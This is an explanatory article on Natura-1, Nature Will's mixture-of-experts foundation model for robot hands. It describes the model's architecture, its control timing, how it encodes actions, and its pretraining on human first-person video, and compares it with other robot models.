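# Natura-1, Nature Will's foundation model for robot hands

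## What Nature Will announced

Natura-1 is an artificial intelligence model that controls robot hands. It takes in camera images and an instruction in plain language, such as "put the mug on the table", and works out how the fingers should move. Nature Will, a nine-month-old start-up, unveiled it on 13 October 2026. The company published a technical report, *The Will to Act* (行动的意志), and six videos of robot hands doing tasks it had trained them for: wrapping wontons, packing a parcel, brewing tea, making a yoghurt bowl, sticking a protective film on a phone and writing with a calligraphy brush. With a seventh video, shot in a single 29-minute take, the company wants to show that the hands can also manage tasks it never trained them for.

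In the headline of its English press release, *Physical AI Lab Nature Will Unveils Natura-1, First General Foundation Model* (2026), Nature Will claims to have the first general foundation model for the physical world. In the subheading, the company makes the narrower claim that Natura-1 is "Nature Will's first Physical General Foundation Model". The Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (Machine Heart), in *Natura-1发布* ("Natura-1 released", 2026), also presents it as the company's own first. The business outlet LatePost reports in *数百万小时、500 亿参数，自然意志的 Scaling 信仰* ("Millions of hours, 50 billion parameters: Nature Will's faith in scaling", 2026) that the team had earlier considered calling it simply "Model" because there was only one.

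Natura-1 is a foundation model, a large model trained once on broad data and then used or adapted for many tasks, like the language models behind chatbots. It has 50 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the network run for each piece of input. Nature Will pretrained Natura-1 on a million hours of recorded human activity, then post-trained it on a limited amount of data from robots. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on broad data, and post-training is a shorter stage that fits the model to its use.

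The finished model controls the hand in a repeating cycle of looking, deciding and moving that takes 100 milliseconds. The Chinese technology news site DoNews, in a one-line notice of the launch on its page *自然意志* ("Nature Will"), described the control as "millisecond-level", which taken literally would be a hundred times faster. A tenth of a second is still quick enough to correct a slipping grip, at least if the slip is slow.

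### Why a hand is hard to program

To wrap a wonton, a cook holds the wrapper in one palm, picks up some filling with the other hand, then folds the dough over and pinches the edge closed. Most people who cook can do this without thinking. Jiqizhixin opens its article by describing what the task requires of the hands. The palm has to support dough that may change shape at any moment, the fingers have to keep feeling how the dough and filling spring back, and the two hands have to pass the work between them at the right time.

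Every contact changes the object a robot is handling, so a fixed list of movements goes wrong after the first few. When a robot is pinching dough, for example, an instruction to move the left thumb two centimetres to the right works only if the edge of the dough is where the programmer expected it to be, and the previous pinch has already shifted it. The robot has to watch and adjust throughout.

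Factories have mostly avoided the problem by not using robot hands to handle dough. Programmers code every movement of a conventional industrial hand in advance, and the hand copes badly when its surroundings change even slightly, according to *全释硬科技丨追赶漫长演化 机器人灵巧手学会精细操作* (2026), a CCTV News piece on how robot hands learn fine manipulation. Such a hand works well enough for parts that arrive in the same spot every time.

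Another way to make the problem easier is to give the robot a simpler hand. Many robot arms end in a gripper, usually two parallel jaws that open and close. A dexterous hand has several fingers and many joints that move independently. Engineers measure the difference in degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways a mechanism can move. A pair of jaws that opens and closes has one degree of freedom. A human hand has more than 20, and the robot hand that Natura-1 controls has 20.

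The difficulty grows much faster than the number of joints. If each joint could take only ten positions, a gripper would have ten possible poses and a hand with 20 independent joints would have 10^20, or a hundred billion billion. Making a wonton takes two hands, which adds many more. These numbers somewhat overstate the difficulty, since neighbouring poses are much alike and most of the rest are useless. But they explain why nobody gets far by listing every pose, and why so much work in robotics has stuck to grippers. With only two jaws, though, many things people do by supporting, twisting or using both hands together become very awkward.

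In Nature Will's view, earlier teams mostly built either general-purpose controllers for grippers or dexterous systems for one task at a time. Natura-1 is an attempt to combine generality and dexterity in one model.

Even if nobody can write the movements down, a robot might learn them from examples. The direct way to collect examples is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot while a computer records the robot's camera footage and joint movements. A CCTV News reporter demonstrated one such system, which tracks the operator's hand and makes the robot hand copy it. (Operators also use these systems to work in places too dangerous for people.) These recordings are close to ideal for training because they come from the same body that will later perform the movements. But they are expensive, and Jiqizhixin describes collecting them with a dexterous hand as slow and difficult.

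The Nature Will team told the outlet that it sees a deeper problem, which is that a robot can collect data only in places where it can already do the work, and it needs data from those places to do the work. Adding operators and robots increases the scale of collection but doesn't remove this dependency, so the team concluded that the data had to come from a source other than robots.

People are an obvious source of training data because they handle objects all day. First-person human data, also called egocentric data, consist of video from cameras that people wear as they work, sometimes with records of their hand movements from gloves. Collecting these data requires no robot, and people can record in any kitchen or workshop that allows it. But video of a human hand contains no commands for a robot's joints, so robot data are used in post-training to connect human hand movements to those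 commands.

*EgoScale* (2026), a project by Nvidia and other institutions, used this recipe eight months before Natura-1. The researchers pretrained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video with labeled hand movements. They then added a short intermediate training stage on matched human and robot data, and ran the model on a hand with 22 degrees of freedom. Its average success rate was 54% higher than a baseline without the pretraining. Human video had therefore already helped a many-jointed robot hand before Nature Will published anything, although the *EgoScale* team still needed some matching robot data.

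Nature Will also wants the hand to take on new tasks "zero-shot". LatePost uses the term to mean that the developers have not trained the model for the task being tested, or used post-training data with the same combination of object, scene and instruction. This is a stricter demand than learning a new task from a few examples, and it matters commercially because teaching a robot each new job separately is a large part of what robots cost.

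### The company

Ding Ning, an assistant professor in the Department of Electronic Engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Nature Will in January 2026. He came to robot hands from a different part of AI, and neither his laboratory's profile of him nor his department page mentions robots. The laboratory profile, TsinghuaC3I's *Ning Ding*, describes his field as general-purpose AI with strong reasoning abilities and its use in scientific discovery, and credits him with more than 16,000 citations. The department page adds the "Ultra" series, data-driven work on alignment (fitting a model's behaviour to what people want from it), and a contribution to PRIME, a reinforcement learning method with dense rewards, meaning feedback at many points instead of only at the end.

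Nature Will's team told Jiqizhixin that it had borrowed the idea of growing the model and the data together from language-model research. It first tested the architecture on small models and small amounts of data, then scaled up once the direction looked right. It had not decided at the outset that the model must have 50 billion parameters. LatePost, which interviewed several of the researchers, compares the team to a language-model laboratory. The researchers, who summed up their goal in English as "make everything scalable", built their own recording gloves and data pipelines and wrote their own software for training and running the model.

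Ding told LatePost that he kept wondering whether the model would work until the final version came out of training, even though the team had run every ablation it could. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a system to find out whether that part matters.

Nature Will's stated aim is "physical AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Nature Will's physical version is a general model that can perceive, predict, reason and act in the real world, using the result of each action to make its next decision. The team told Jiqizhixin that it is pursuing this aim because it thinks that a general foundation model for the physical world may be possible, and that people can now collect first-person data on a large enough scale. The million hours relate mostly to the second judgement.

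Natura-1 covers a small part of that ambition. In *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence*, a summary of his own Forbes article, the technology journalist John Koetsier (2026) describes it as focused on hands, unlike the full humanoid robot brains on which companies such as Figure are spending billions. Nature Will's researchers told LatePost that the model is a first step, still early in its development, and that its 59% success rate on the company's own tests leaves plenty of room for improvement.

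Nature Will appears to be based in Beijing, although its press release has a San Francisco dateline. Jiqizhixin calls it a Beijing company, its legal entity is 北京自然意志科技有限公司 (roughly "Beijing Nature Will Technology"), and the founder's university is in Beijing. A dateline shows where a company chose to issue a release, so it is weak evidence of an office and weaker evidence of a headquarters. Nature Will may well have people in San Francisco, but what they do there is unclear.

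In July 2026, wholly owned subsidiaries of Ant Group, the financial technology company behind Alipay, and CATL, the battery maker, became shareholders in Nature Will, the Securities Times reported in *蚂蚁集团、宁德时代入股智能机器人研发商自然意志* ("Ant Group and CATL take stakes in the robot developer Nature Will", 2026), citing data from the business-information service Qichacha. Nature Will's registered capital rose to 1.7772 million yuan, about 260,000 US dollars. Registered capital is the formal sum in a Chinese company's registration, not the amount invested, and investors in start-ups commonly pay many times the registered value of their shares. The newspaper didn't report how much Ant and CATL paid or give a valuation.

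Nature Will raised money during a funding boom in embodied AI, the branch of AI that deals with robots and other machines that act in the world. Chinese companies in the field raised 93.5 billion yuan (13.8 billion dollars) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026). The average across 322 deals was about 290 million yuan, but Nature Will's round could have been much smaller or larger.

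### What outsiders can use

Judging by public sources, outsiders can only read about Natura-1 and watch it. There is no sign that by early December 2026 Nature Will had released the model's weights (its parameters), which would let anyone with suitable computers run a copy, or sold access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send data to a model on the developer's machines and get its output back. There is also no sign that by then the company was selling the hand or had published a newer version of the model.

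Some other companies have been more open with their robot models. On the day of the Natura-1 launch, the American company Physical Intelligence announced that its latest models were available in a test version of its API, which has a waiting list. Customers can upload their own data, fine-tune a model on it and use the model to control their own robots over the internet. The video-generation company Runway describes its robot model as open-weight in *Praxis-1*. Still, many leading robot models remain closed, and a start-up has obvious reasons to keep its only product to itself.

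For now, Nature Will is the only source of evidence about its model. Koetsier wrote that there are "still big questions about its real-world success rates and rigorous testing". A laboratory with a dexterous hand and wontons to test it on could answer some of them in a week or two if it had access to the model. In a second, much more excited summary of the same article, Koetsier wrote that the robot picks up mugs it has never seen, but this also relies on Nature Will's account.

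Nature Will's researchers told LatePost that each of the six task videos is continuous and runs at its original speed. They conceded that this would not be enough to dispel the market's doubts, so they also made the 29-minute video. They said that in future they want more and more people to "play" with Natura-1 in person.

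## How the model is built

Developers of robot models usually start with a large network already trained on text, pictures or video and extend it to produce movements. One of the two main designs is built around a language-centred network and the other around a video generator. Nature Will says that Natura-1 follows neither. Following a single instruction, "put the mug on the table", through both designs helps in judging this claim.

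### Starting from language

Developers build a vision-language-action model (VLA) on top of a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about a photograph. The software cuts the camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. It also turns the words of the instruction into tokens. All the tokens pass through a transformer, a network of many layers that changes each token's numbers depending on the other tokens, a step called attention. After enough layers, the token for the word "mug" and the tokens for the patches that show the mug carry information about each other, and the network could state in words where the mug is.

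The vision-language model still can't move the robot's hand, so the developers add a part that outputs actions. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) uses a second transformer that runs alongside the vision-language model and exchanges information with it at every layer. This second transformer outputs a short series of joint movements. The robot carries out some of them, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

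The two halves begin training in very different states. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), for example, adds an action decoder to the pretrained vision-language model Qwen3.5-4B. The pretrained model can already interpret text and images, but the decoder starts from random values. If the developers aren't careful, the decoder's early errors can damage what the pretrained model has learned.

### Starting from video

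In a world-action model (WAM), the borrowed network predicts video. It was trained to continue clips from their opening frames, which is hard to do well without learning a good deal about how objects behave. For example, a mug tilts when something pushes its rim and falls when nothing holds it. From the camera image and the instruction, the network can generate a short clip of the mug being placed on the table. The developers then need the finger movements that would reproduce what the clip shows.

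*Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier models and describes two common ways WAMs produce movements. Some predict the video first and then work out which movement leads from one frame to the next. Others generate video and movements together.

Runway's Praxis-1 is a video model turned into a robot controller. It shares its base with the company's general world models, learns mostly from third-person video, and relies little on teleoperated demonstrations, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026).

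Generating video of the future takes time, though, and a robot can act without it. *Motus2* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict both movements and future images, but in ordinary control the model produces only the movements. From the stage of training where robot data come in, the model also can't use the images it predicts for a stretch of time when predicting the movements for that same stretch. When the robot is running, the model therefore turns pictures and an instruction into movements, as a VLA does. It still differs from a VLA in its training, where the same weights also had to predict how each movement would change the scene.

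### What Nature Will says it did instead

The head of model architecture at Nature Will told LatePost that Natura-1 borrows from both VLAs and WAMs but differs from them in two ways. The first is that it puts all modalities (kinds of data, such as text, video or movement) in one sequence of tokens and ranks none above the others. In a VLA, by this account, the language model does the central reasoning and the other parts support it, while in a WAM the video generator has that role. LatePost mentions a joke by the Nvidia scientist Jim Fan that VLAs are really "LVAs", with language first.

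The company reasons that if one modality is central, improving the model mostly means finding more data of that kind. Without a central modality, the architecture head said, the team can arrange every modality in the sequence in whatever way scales best. The team also said that it had no reference to work from and didn't know at first what the model would look like.

According to Jiqizhixin, Natura-1 is a single mixture-of-experts transformer trained jointly on language, images, video and action, whereas many other systems use separate modules to understand the instruction, predict how the world will change and generate the movement.

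Natura-1 also differs from many robotics systems in being closer to "end-to-end", with one network covering everything from camera input to hand movement. Many teams split the work between a "brain" that plans and a "cerebellum" that controls movement, and some build a separate cerebellum just for a dexterous hand. Nature Will put hand control into the main model. Its researchers told LatePost that the same network handles video, movement, the user's intention, memory, motor control and even some ability to act as an agent. But LatePost also reports that the basic model scored higher after the team added memory, error correction and other abilities, so the basic model may not have included everything the researchers described.

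The architecture head defends the choice by arguing that words describe finger movements poorly. When a planner reduces a movement to "pinch the edge of the wrapper", it loses some of the information about contact, force and continuous motion. This is a good argument against systems whose planner passes written sub-tasks to a controller, but it is weaker against the VLA design in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, where the two halves exchange internal numbers at every layer instead of text.

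"End-to-end" also doesn't include direct control of the motors. Robot joints normally have their own small controllers, which adjust the motor current hundreds or thousands of times a second, and a model that makes ten decisions a second can't replace them.

It is also unclear whether Natura-1 uses touch. Jiqizhixin lists its inputs as language and vision, but the model may well use touch or joint positions without the press having mentioned it. Bi and colleagues argue that vision alone often leaves it ambiguous whether a fingertip is slipping, or whether a grasp has formed or been released, so they added a small tactile network to Motus2.

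Press accounts of Natura-1 don't give the number of experts, the number of parameters active at once, the training objective, the format of the movements the model outputs, how many it outputs at a time, or the hardware it runs on.

### Fifty billion parameters, only some of them running

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through nearly all of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer holds many alternative sub-networks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few. A small calculation called the router decides which. For a token x, it gives every expert i a score sᵢ(x) and keeps the k experts with the highest scores. In a common version, the output of the layer is

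y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), where gᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ(x)) / Σ exp(sⱼ(x)).

Here Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output for the token, gᵢ(x) is the weight on that output, and both sums run over only the k chosen experts. If a layer has 64 experts, k is 2, and the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the other 62 experts do no computation for that token.

Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and any specialisation among the experts is a by-product. The word "expert" is therefore a little misleading, since nobody assigns each sub-network a speciality such as mugs or thumbs. Developers usually have to add a correction so that the router doesn't send everything to the same few experts while the rest learn nothing.

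This is why an MoE model has two sizes. The total counts every parameter, and the active count covers only those that run for one token. For example, a 50-billion-parameter model might have 10 billion parameters that run for every token and 40 billion that belong to experts. If two of its 64 experts run, they contribute 1.25 billion, so the active count is about 11 billion. Natura-1's ratio of active to total parameters could be quite different. Without that ratio, comparing the model's size with that of an ordinary 5- or 10-billion-parameter model means very little.

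Robotics researchers were already using mixtures of experts (MoE). *DiTEA*, by Li and Wang, puts one in a VLA for robot manipulation, and *UniW(A)M* (2026) is an MoE framework for world models and WAMs. The technique suits a model with no central modality, because video tokens and movement tokens can go to different experts and still share attention. If Nature Will reserved some experts for movement and others for language, the design would be rather like the VLA with two parallel transformers. It differs more from earlier models if the router can send movement and language tokens to the same experts.

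### A tenth of a second

The usual 16-bit format takes two bytes per parameter, so 50 billion parameters fill 100 gigabytes of memory. Routing doesn't reduce this, because the next token may need any of the experts. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would need two of them, and the model also needs memory for its intermediate results. Storing each parameter in 8 or 4 bits would cut the total to 50 or 25 gigabytes, but this usually makes a model somewhat less accurate.

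Speed is the other constraint. A transformer does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. If one decision involves 1,000 tokens of image and text, a model that used all 50 billion parameters would need about 10^14 operations per decision, or 10^15 per second at ten decisions a second. That is about the theoretical peak of an H100, which real programs rarely reach. With 11 billion active parameters, the model needs about 22% as many operations.

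The saving on memory traffic is much smaller. A thousand tokens will probably use most of the experts, so the chip still has to read most of the 100 gigabytes for every decision, or close to a terabyte each second. Data-centre chips can do this comfortably, but most of the small computers that fit inside a robot can't, so it is plausible that Natura-1 runs on a server unless it is heavily compressed.

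Physical Intelligence's customers already control robots that way, and Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) announces a WAM, available through a public API, for two-armed robots with grippers. If Natura-1's 100-millisecond figure covers the whole cycle, the camera exposure, the calculation and any trip over a network would all have to fit within it.

A mug that slips out of the fingers falls about five centimetres in a tenth of a second, so the first picture in which the model could detect the drop may come too late.

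A model that makes ten decisions a second can still move the hand smoothly if it outputs an action chunk, a series of future movements produced in one go, as most current robot models do. In the standard scheme, described in *NAT* (Jawaid, Swerdlow and Xiang, 2026), the model predicts H future actions from one observation, the robot executes the first s of them, and the model predicts again from a new observation. For example, a chunk of 32 movements at 50 per second covers 0.64 seconds. With a new decision every tenth of a second, the robot would carry out the first five movements and discard the other 27.

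If the robot carried out the whole chunk, it would be working from an old picture for more than half a second, which is risky with dough. But replacing chunks often can make the hand jump between them, because the model generates each one separately. One chunk may take the hand round the left of the mug and the next round the right. Developers reduce the jump with real-time chunking. They fix the movements that the robot will make while the model is calculating, and the model fills in the rest of the new chunk so that it continues from them.

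It is not known whether Natura-1 does any of this. It seems very likely that the model outputs joint positions in chunks of some kind, since a 50-billion-parameter model could hardly produce them one set at a time fast enough for smooth motion.

### How to write down a movement

A language model outputs tokens from a fixed list, but a robot's joint angles vary continuously. A joint can be at 31 degrees or 31.4, so a developer has to decide before training how the model will express these angles.

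The simplest method is to divide each joint's range into bins and give each bin a token. This takes one token per joint for each movement, so two hands with 20 degrees of freedom each need 1,280 tokens for a chunk of 32 movements, not counting the arms. A model that produces tokens one at a time, as chatbots do, would have less than a tenth of a millisecond for each.

Compression shortens the sequence. FAST describes each joint's path as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations, rounds the amount of each and packs the result, somewhat like image compression. A neural action tokenizer learns the compression from data instead. The version by Jawaid and colleagues reduces 32 movements of up to seven joints to 14 tokens. Forty joints would have to be split into six groups, which would take 84 tokens. The tokens are in time order, so the robot can start moving before the model has finished the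 chunk.

The main alternative, flow matching, does without tokens for movements. In training, developers take a recorded movement x, mix it with random noise ε, and ask the network how to get back. In the notation of Bi and colleagues, the mixture at noise level σ is

x_σ = (1 − σ)x + σε,

and the network has to predict the difference v = ε − x. If the true joint position is 0.4 on some scale, the noise is 1.0 and σ is one half, the network gets 0.7 and should answer 0.6. Subtracting half of 0.6 from 0.7 gives 0.4 again. To act, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in a few steps, for all the joints and moments in the chunk at once. Because the starting noise differs each time, the model can settle on one of several good movements. A network trained simply to give the average answer might steer the hand between the left-hand route and the right-hand route, straight into the mug.

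These choices affect results a good deal. Jawaid and colleagues trained one policy (a model that chooses actions) per tokenizer on four sets of simulated tasks. Average success ranged from 29.0% with the weakest tokenizer to 47.0% with their own, and FAST reached 43.4%. Their tokenizer was slightly behind FAST on one of the four sets and behind another learned tokenizer on a second.

If a model learns from people, the format also has to cover both human and robot hands. Wu and colleagues use a standard 3D model of the human hand and describe each video frame with three tokens, one for each hand and one for the camera. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* gives every robot, from a single gripper to a pair of dexterous hands, positions in one long list of numbers, and robots share positions where their bodies have something in common. Jawaid and colleagues found that a tokenizer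 trained only on human hand motion did nearly as well as those trained on robot data. This is encouraging for Nature Will, whose pretraining data come from people, but the tests didn't involve Natura-1 or its hand.

This helps explain a Nature Will researcher's remark to LatePost that action is the most important thing, and that any change to it is "devastating" because it basically means the training was for nothing. In a model that outputs tokens, training ties particular tokens to particular movements across billions of parameters. If the code that maps tokens to movements changes, the token that used to curl the index finger might now open the thumb. Jawaid and colleagues avoid this by training their tokenizer first and then freezing it while the policy learns. A flow-matching model would have a similar problem if its developers reordered the joints or switched from joint angles to fingertip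 positions.

"For nothing" is probably too strong as a general rule, because a network that has learned what mugs look like doesn't lose that when the movement format changes. Jawaid and colleagues took a vision-language model that had never output an action and trained it on 1,800 hours of robot data in their format before fine-tuning it. Its average results on four simulated benchmarks were better than when they fine-tuned it directly, so a pretrained model can learn a new format with further training. But the remark may be closer to the truth for Natura-1 than for most models. The developers of a VLA can replace the action part and keep the rest, whereas Nature Will built movement into the whole network during the longest and most expensive stage of training, so Natura-1 has no separate part to replace.

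### Whether this is a third path

Nature Will calls its design a third path beyond VLAs and WAMs, but Natura-1 is a VLA under the loosest definitions. *WALL-WM* (2026), a technical report from X Square Robot, uses the term for any robot model that predicts actions from visual and language inputs. If Natura-1 also learns to predict future video alongside its actions, as its joint training on both suggests, it has a fair claim to be a WAM too. The company must mean, more narrowly, that the model isn't built around a network for a single modality. Other teams came close to this design in 2026.

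Motus2 resembles Natura-1 most in its purpose. ShengShu Technology (2026) unveiled it in a press release dated 14 September, a month before Natura-1, and it also learns from first-person human video and controls two dexterous hands. One set of weights does three jobs. As a policy it proposes a chunk of actions A, as a simulator it predicts the images Z that would follow, and as an evaluator it estimates the progress Y towards the goal. Bi and colleagues write the whole as a product, in which c stands for the instruction and what the cameras have recorded so far:

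p(A, Z, Y | c) = π(A | c) · p(Z | c, A) · p(Y | c, A, Z).

The model generates the actions first, then the predicted images and the score, because each factor depends on the ones before it. For harder decisions, it can propose several chunks, simulate them all and keep the one with the best score. The researchers calculate the training scores from recordings of successful attempts, dividing the length of a segment by the time remaining when it starts. A two-second segment that starts ten seconds into a 30-second task scores 2/20, or 0.1. The simulator and the evaluator also learn from failed attempts, but the policy does not, because it shouldn't copy them.

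Motus2 already puts prediction, action and judgement in one network, but it does not treat language, video and action as equals in Nature Will's sense. Bi and colleagues started from a video-generation model, and language enters the network separately while video and action share the main sequence. They describe Motus2's policy as a WAM.

*SUAVE* (2026), which appeared in the same month as Natura-1, goes further towards treating video, actions and language equally. All three share a single vocabulary of tokens. In training, the researchers hide some tokens of any kind, and the transformer has to fill them in. If a human video has no record of actions, they leave the missing actions out of the calculation, so human and robot recordings can be used in the same training stage. Nature Will's team may have had no earlier work to refer to, but others were arriving at a similar idea at about the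 same time.

The American company Generalist had also rejected both labels months earlier, writing in *Beyond World Models* (2026) that it has never called its models VLAs or world models. It says it trained about 99% of the parameters in its GEN-1 model from scratch. It regards training on pictures and text as a "crutch" for teams without enough robot data, and predicts that training from scratch always wins given enough data and computing power. GEN-1's predecessor, described in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, had already learned to think and act at the same time. *Beyond World Models* doesn't describe how GEN-1 arranges its modalities, so the model's design may resemble Natura-1's less than the companies' arguments resemble each other.

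Training from scratch and treating modalities equally are separate choices, and the press accounts don't make clear which of them Nature Will made. A team could copy a language model's weights into Natura-1's transformer and then train it on all modalities jointly. The model would have no separate language module, but it would already have had extensive training on language. Borrowing weights would be sensible, but "no modality in charge" would then describe the architecture more than what the network had learned.

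Training a model from scratch doesn't ensure that video and action count equally. A single video frame may need hundreds of tokens where the hands need two or three, so most of the training will go into getting the images right unless the developers correct for the difference. In Motus2, Bi and colleagues put explicit weights on the video, action and evaluation errors. Nature Will must also have decided how to weight them, and may have chosen unequal weights, since it calls action the most important thing.

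Nature Will shares most of its approach with other teams, including joint training, a single set of weights, experts, human video and rejection of the labels VLA and WAM. The combination seems to be its own, since none of these teams describes a 50-billion-parameter mixture of experts that takes in all four kinds of data on an equal footing and directly controls many-jointed hands. Natura-1 is therefore a distinct design, though judging by the published descriptions, it is closer to other models than the word "path" suggests.

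### The comparison that would settle it

An ablation could test whether treating the modalities equally helps. Nature Will would train a second version of Natura-1 with the same data, action format, total and active parameters, and amount of compute. The only difference would be that this version is built around one modality, for example with a language-centred network that processes the scene and a separate decoder that produces the movements. A third version could be built around a video model. All three would attempt the same tasks on the same hands, enough times to rule out luck. Removing video from the training data would be easier, but it would only show whether video is useful.

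The team could do this with models of one or two billion parameters, since it tested its architecture at small scale anyway. Founder Ding Ning said the team ran every ablation it could, so it may already have done something similar. No such result has appeared in the press accounts.

Wu and colleagues give an example of how to do it. Their network has three modes: recovering hand motion from a video, predicting video from a given motion, and planning both together. They trained one version on all three modes and others on a single mode, keeping the starting weights, the number of steps (5,000) and everything else the same. Training on all three cut the average error in hand-joint positions from 113.5 to 86.9 millimetres. It also raised the plans' score for how well the action unfolds from 1.88 to 2.89 on a five-point scale.

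These large gains from joint training support part of Nature Will's case, but they aren't evidence for or against equality, because all the versions use the same pretrained video model. The planning scores are also limited evidence, because they come from a vision-language model that rated generated videos, and a robot can still drop an object while following a plan that looks right on video.

Anyone running the test on Natura-1 would also have to decide what counts as the same amount of computing. A VLA is built on a language model that somebody else has already used a great deal of computing to train. If that computing counts, the equal design has a much better chance of winning. A start-up choosing between the two would probably not count it, since it can download a good vision-language model for free.

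## Learning from a million hours of human activity

Vision-language models are available for free, but nobody offers a comparable body of experience in moving a robot hand, so Nature Will turned to recordings of people. Some steps in its argument for this are stronger than others.

### Why the data should come from people

Few robotics researchers would dispute that a general model needs a large amount of varied data. But Nature Will's team told Jiqizhixin that robots need data to do a job and need to be doing the job to gather data. For example, a robot hand that has no recordings from restaurant kitchens will work badly in them, so no restaurant will want it, and nobody will make the recordings. People, however, already work in those kitchens.

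In teleoperation the operator supplies the skill, so a robot can gather data in a kitchen where it could do nothing useful alone. The main obstacle is paying for the robot and the operator long before the robot earns anything. According to Dream Labs, people won't buy a robot until it is useful, but making it useful takes data from that exact robot, which exists only once enough people use it. The company points out that cars avoided this problem because they were useful without any autonomy and their drivers produced data every day.

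Dream Labs started from nearly the same circle, but it is counting on cheap hardware, since a two-armed robot can now cost as little as $2,000, and on a model that can control robots it wasn't trained on. Simulation could also supply data, although according to *ZimaBlue* (2026), a technical report from Joy Future Academy, simulators still miss much of the variety of real materials and contacts. The circle is therefore a good reason to look for data beyond working robots, but it doesn't prove that the data must come from people.

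The case for training on human activity is stronger when the robot has fingers. Dream Labs' model controls grippers, and even putting a cheap gripper arm in every workshop would produce no recordings of fingers pinching dough. Human hands are the only hands with about 20 moving joints that are already used nearly everywhere.

The argument also assumes that a robot hand can learn from a human one, which the circle doesn't support. Only experiments can show whether it can, and how well.

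### Turning a video into joint angles

*EgoScale*, from an Nvidia-led project that used this approach before Nature Will did, describes in detail how to get joint commands from video of human hands.

Their software first works out how the camera moved, because a camera on someone's head swings round whenever the person looks away. It also locates 21 points on each hand, including the wrist. Combining the two gives the wrist's place in the room:

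W_t = T_t · H_t.

Here H_t is the position and orientation of the wrist relative to the camera at time t, and T_t is the position and orientation of the camera relative to the room. The model learns to predict how far the wrist has moved and turned since the start of the action chunk:

ΔW_t = W_0⁻¹ · W_t.

If a person reaches ten centimetres forward while turning their head, the whole picture shifts, but ΔW_t is still ten centimetres forward. The robot's arm takes commands in the same form, so human and robot recordings describe wrist movements the same way.

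Fingers are harder because a person's finger bones and the robot's finger links have different lengths. The researchers use retargeting, in which a program searches at each moment in the video for the angles of the robot hand's 22 joints that best match the human hand's pose, without bending any joint past its limit. These angles label the video in the robot's own units, so the model can train on it almost as if a robot had made the recording. A person has no sensors reporting joint positions, so the researchers use a placeholder for that input.

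The type of label makes a large difference. When the researchers pretrained with wrist movements alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Fingertip position labels helped on some tasks, but small errors in the positions could turn into implausible joint angles. Joint angle labels gave the most consistent results.

Many hours of human video come with labels that would be of limited use for training a dexterous hand. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each hand by the pose of its wrist and the distance between its thumb and index finger. This is enough to control a gripper, but a model for a hand with 20 joints would learn very little about the other three fingers, except what it could pick up from the images.

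Tracking hands in ordinary video is also noisy, especially when an object such as a mug hides the fingers. Gloves with sensors avoid this problem. For about 50 hours of its data, *EgoScale* used gloves that record 25 joints. It added 829 hours that other researchers had recorded with Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks hands more accurately than software working from plain video. Video methods are improving, however. An article on Sina Finance, *把世界模型倒过来用* ("Using a world model in reverse", 2026), describes a system called Anneal that runs a video-generating model backwards to extract the 3D skeletons of both hands from a clip in 6.7 seconds, without a separate hand detector.

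Researchers can also use video that has no movement labels. In its first stage of training, the *ZimaBlue* model only predicts what the camera will see next, and it learns about movements later, from robots. *DreamDojo* (2026) trained a world model on 44,000 hours of first-person video. In place of the missing labels, it uses latent actions, which are codes that a network infers from how one frame changes into the next. Natura-1 trains on video and action together, so in principle it could use both labelled and unlabelled footage. The press accounts don't give the proportions of each.

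### What the recordings leave out

Fingers resting on a paper cup look almost the same as fingers squeezing it just hard enough to hold it. Neither cameras nor gloves that measure only joint angles record the force or feeling of contact. That is a serious loss when the task is making wontons, since the cook judges largely by feel whether the edge has sealed.

Other teams are trying to fill the gap in touch data in two ways. *Ego2Real* (2026) uses first-person demonstrations that include touch recordings, which requires collecting new data. *Ego2Contact* (2026) predicts touch from first-person video, which would make existing footage more useful if it works well. But this method can recover only contact that leaves a visible trace, such as a dent in dough. A model pretrained on plain video would have to learn the rest from robot data.

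The differences between human and robot hands also cause problems. Retargeting copies the shape of the hand, but a robot thumb in the right shape may still stop a few millimetres short of the rim of the mug. Human skin is also soft and grips well, so people can use contacts that would slip on harder fingertips. However, the hands don't have to match perfectly. *EgoScale* prepared its labels for a hand with 22 joints, then tested the pretrained model on a Unitree G1 robot, whose three-fingered hand has only seven degrees of freedom. The robot's success rate on both test tasks was more than 30 percentage points higher than without human pretraining.

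A model that predicts the next frames of a video can do quite well by copying the background, such as a kitchen, without learning much about what the hands are doing. In *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this shortcut less useful by giving the model one person's demonstration and having it predict how another person would do the same task, often in a different place.

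After this training, the model predicted movements in unfamiliar robot footage with 68.5% accuracy, compared with 55.6% for a model trained on single clips. After both had also trained on robot data, the model using the new method had a 68.3% success rate on the MimicDroid benchmark, compared with 40.9% for the video model without it. The gain came from about 10,000 hours of paired clips, many of which reused the same footage, so how a team uses its data can evidently matter as much as how much it has.

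### A million hours, then some robot data

Nature Will followed the pretraining with a single round of post-training on what Jiqizhixin calls "limited" robot data. Two months earlier, the American company Dyna Robotics (2026) had also pretrained its DYNA-2 model on a million hours of footage, which it equates to 170 years of waking life.

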